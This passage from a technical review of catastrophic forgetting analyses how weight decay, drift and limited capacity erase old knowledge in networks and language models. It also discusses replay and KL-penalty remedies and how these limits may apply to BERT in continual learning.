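The theorem starts from the point t₀ at which the network makes no more training errors and its weight vectors have lined up with the average representations of the current classes, as happens in neural collapse. Let S be the space that these averages span after subtracting their common mean. The output layer reads only the part of a representation that lies in S. A change outside S affects no score, so the error has no gradient that would cause one. If the average of an old class lies entirely outside S, only weight decay acts on it:

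μ(t) = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) μ(t₀)

The main CIFAR-100 experiments with networks trained from random weights used a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. At those settings, the average would shrink by one part in 100,000 per step and halve about every 69,000 steps.

Old classes become harder to separate as their averages shrink towards the same point while their examples stay spread out. Lanzillotta and colleagues measure separability as the squared distance between two class averages, divided by the total variance of the two classes. Up to a constant factor, it develops as

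R(t) = 1 / (β / (1 − ηλ)^(2(t − t₀)) + 1)

where β measures the size of the current class averages. With β fixed at 1, R is 0.5 at the start, 0.2 after the old averages have halved once and 0.06 after they have halved twice. Without weight decay, R stays constant unless β grows. But weight decay also keeps β from growing too large, so it both erases old classes and indirectly protects them.

The result depends on strong assumptions:

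- The old class averages must have no component in S, which was nearly true in the image networks the researchers measured.
- Training must use plain gradient descent with a small learning rate.
- The spread of old examples within S must keep a fixed pattern.
- The freeze outside S must also hold for old inputs, although the proof derives it from the current training data.

Lanzillotta and colleagues add that their theory leaves out the early part of training, which probably matters most for how forgetting begins.

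The artificial-language experiments show that the theorem does not cover every way a model can lose its representations. Those models lost their representations even without weight decay, when the theorem predicts that the representations would stay frozen. The models were trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately and can therefore move representations outside S even when the gradient does not. They also never reached zero error, because several next symbols are often possible. With strong weight decay, the representations failed after about 1/(ηλ) steps, matching the theorem's time constant.

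A second theorem by Lanzillotta and colleagues, on replay, assumes that the representations of old classes are a mixture of those from a network that replays nothing and those from a network that replays everything. Under this assumption, any amount of replay keeps separability above zero however long training lasts, although a small store of examples can still leave the output layer misaligned.

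### Overwriting when there is no room

Drift and decay can destroy old knowledge even if the model has plenty of room for it. A full model, however, can store new information only by losing some of the old.

Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A model with 6 million parameters could therefore hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. One model of that size, pretrained on 100 billion tokens, could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

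To control this trade-off, they added a penalty to the training error:

total error = error on new text + c × KL

The KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions on old text have moved from those of the original model, and c sets the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty, every model reached a fixed target for Spanish but forgot a great deal of English. With a strong penalty, small models and models pretrained for a long time forgot less but missed the Spanish target even after 100 passes through the data.

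Marek and colleagues measured only the models' predictions, not their representations, but their results still suggest that the English knowledge was overwritten. If it had only been hidden, training with the penalty should have been able to restore access to it while the model learned Spanish.

The self-generated replay that worked for the Llama model learning Verilog can also protect a whole sequence of tasks if the model has spare capacity. In one test, a model with 2 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers, reverse digits, sort them and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Ordinary training wiped out its accuracy on the earlier tasks. When the researchers instead saved a copy of the model before each new task, had the copy generate examples of the old tasks and mixed these into training, the model forgot nothing.

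The method also worked on ordinary text. A model with 205 million parameters was pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages and then trained on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Penalising changes on self-generated text protected the old knowledge about as well as using the real pretraining text. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning.

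Here too, models that reached the same Spanish error with a lower learning rate forgot less English. They needed proportionally more steps, so cutting the rate to a third tripled the training time. By the drift formula, this would reduce the random movement to √3/3, or about 58%, of its former size. But the benefit levelled off at low rates, presumably because learning Spanish requires some steady movement of the weights whatever the learning rate. With replay, the models could train quickly at a high rate without forgetting much.

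Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and a single new task. Marek and colleagues also inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining error rather than measuring how much information the models had stored.

### How far these limits apply to BERT

At 32 texts per step, the five-dataset sequence of Tao and colleagues took about 18,000 steps, and their question answering runs took 60,000. Fine-tuning on the artificial language ran for up to 10 million steps. These counts are not directly comparable, since the English and French model began to lose its representations after about 100 steps. Finding out whether drift erodes a BERT model's old tasks would require testing BERT itself at several learning rates.

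The published scores show little sign of steady drift. If random movement were the main cause of loss, BERT should have lost the most from the datasets it learned first, but the number of later datasets does not explain the differences in what it kept. Drift could still matter in a longer sequence. Twenty datasets of the same size would take about 72,000 steps, and four times as many steps would double the random movement.

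With an assumed coefficient of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00003, weight decay would have shrunk the weights by only about 0.5% over 18,000 steps. But slow erosion like the erosion Palit and colleagues found in stored facts does not depend on weight decay, and could also continue in a longer sequence.

BERT probably doesn't forget old tasks because it runs out of capacity. A label carries 2 bits when there are 4 news topics to choose from and 3.8 bits when there are 14 encyclopedia categories, so memorising every label in the five datasets would take at most about 1.6 million bits. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, BERT's 110 million parameters could hold 220 to 440 million bits. That per-parameter estimate comes from generative models, and pretraining has already used an unknown part of the capacity. But a BERT trained on all five datasets together did about as well as separate models, so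 one model can hold all five tasks.

The smallest BERT models kept only about half of what they had gained, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Tao and colleagues did not report joint training for the small models, so we cannot separate limited capacity from other effects of size in their results.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how much BERT can hold over a longer sequence, and they know of no method for detecting when a model has reached its capacity. The CLINC150 sequence that Zheng and colleagues used has 15 tasks but only about 15,000 training texts in all, roughly an eighth of a single dataset in the five-task sequence. It tests whether BERT-style models can handle many task changes, but provides little evidence about the effect of very long training.
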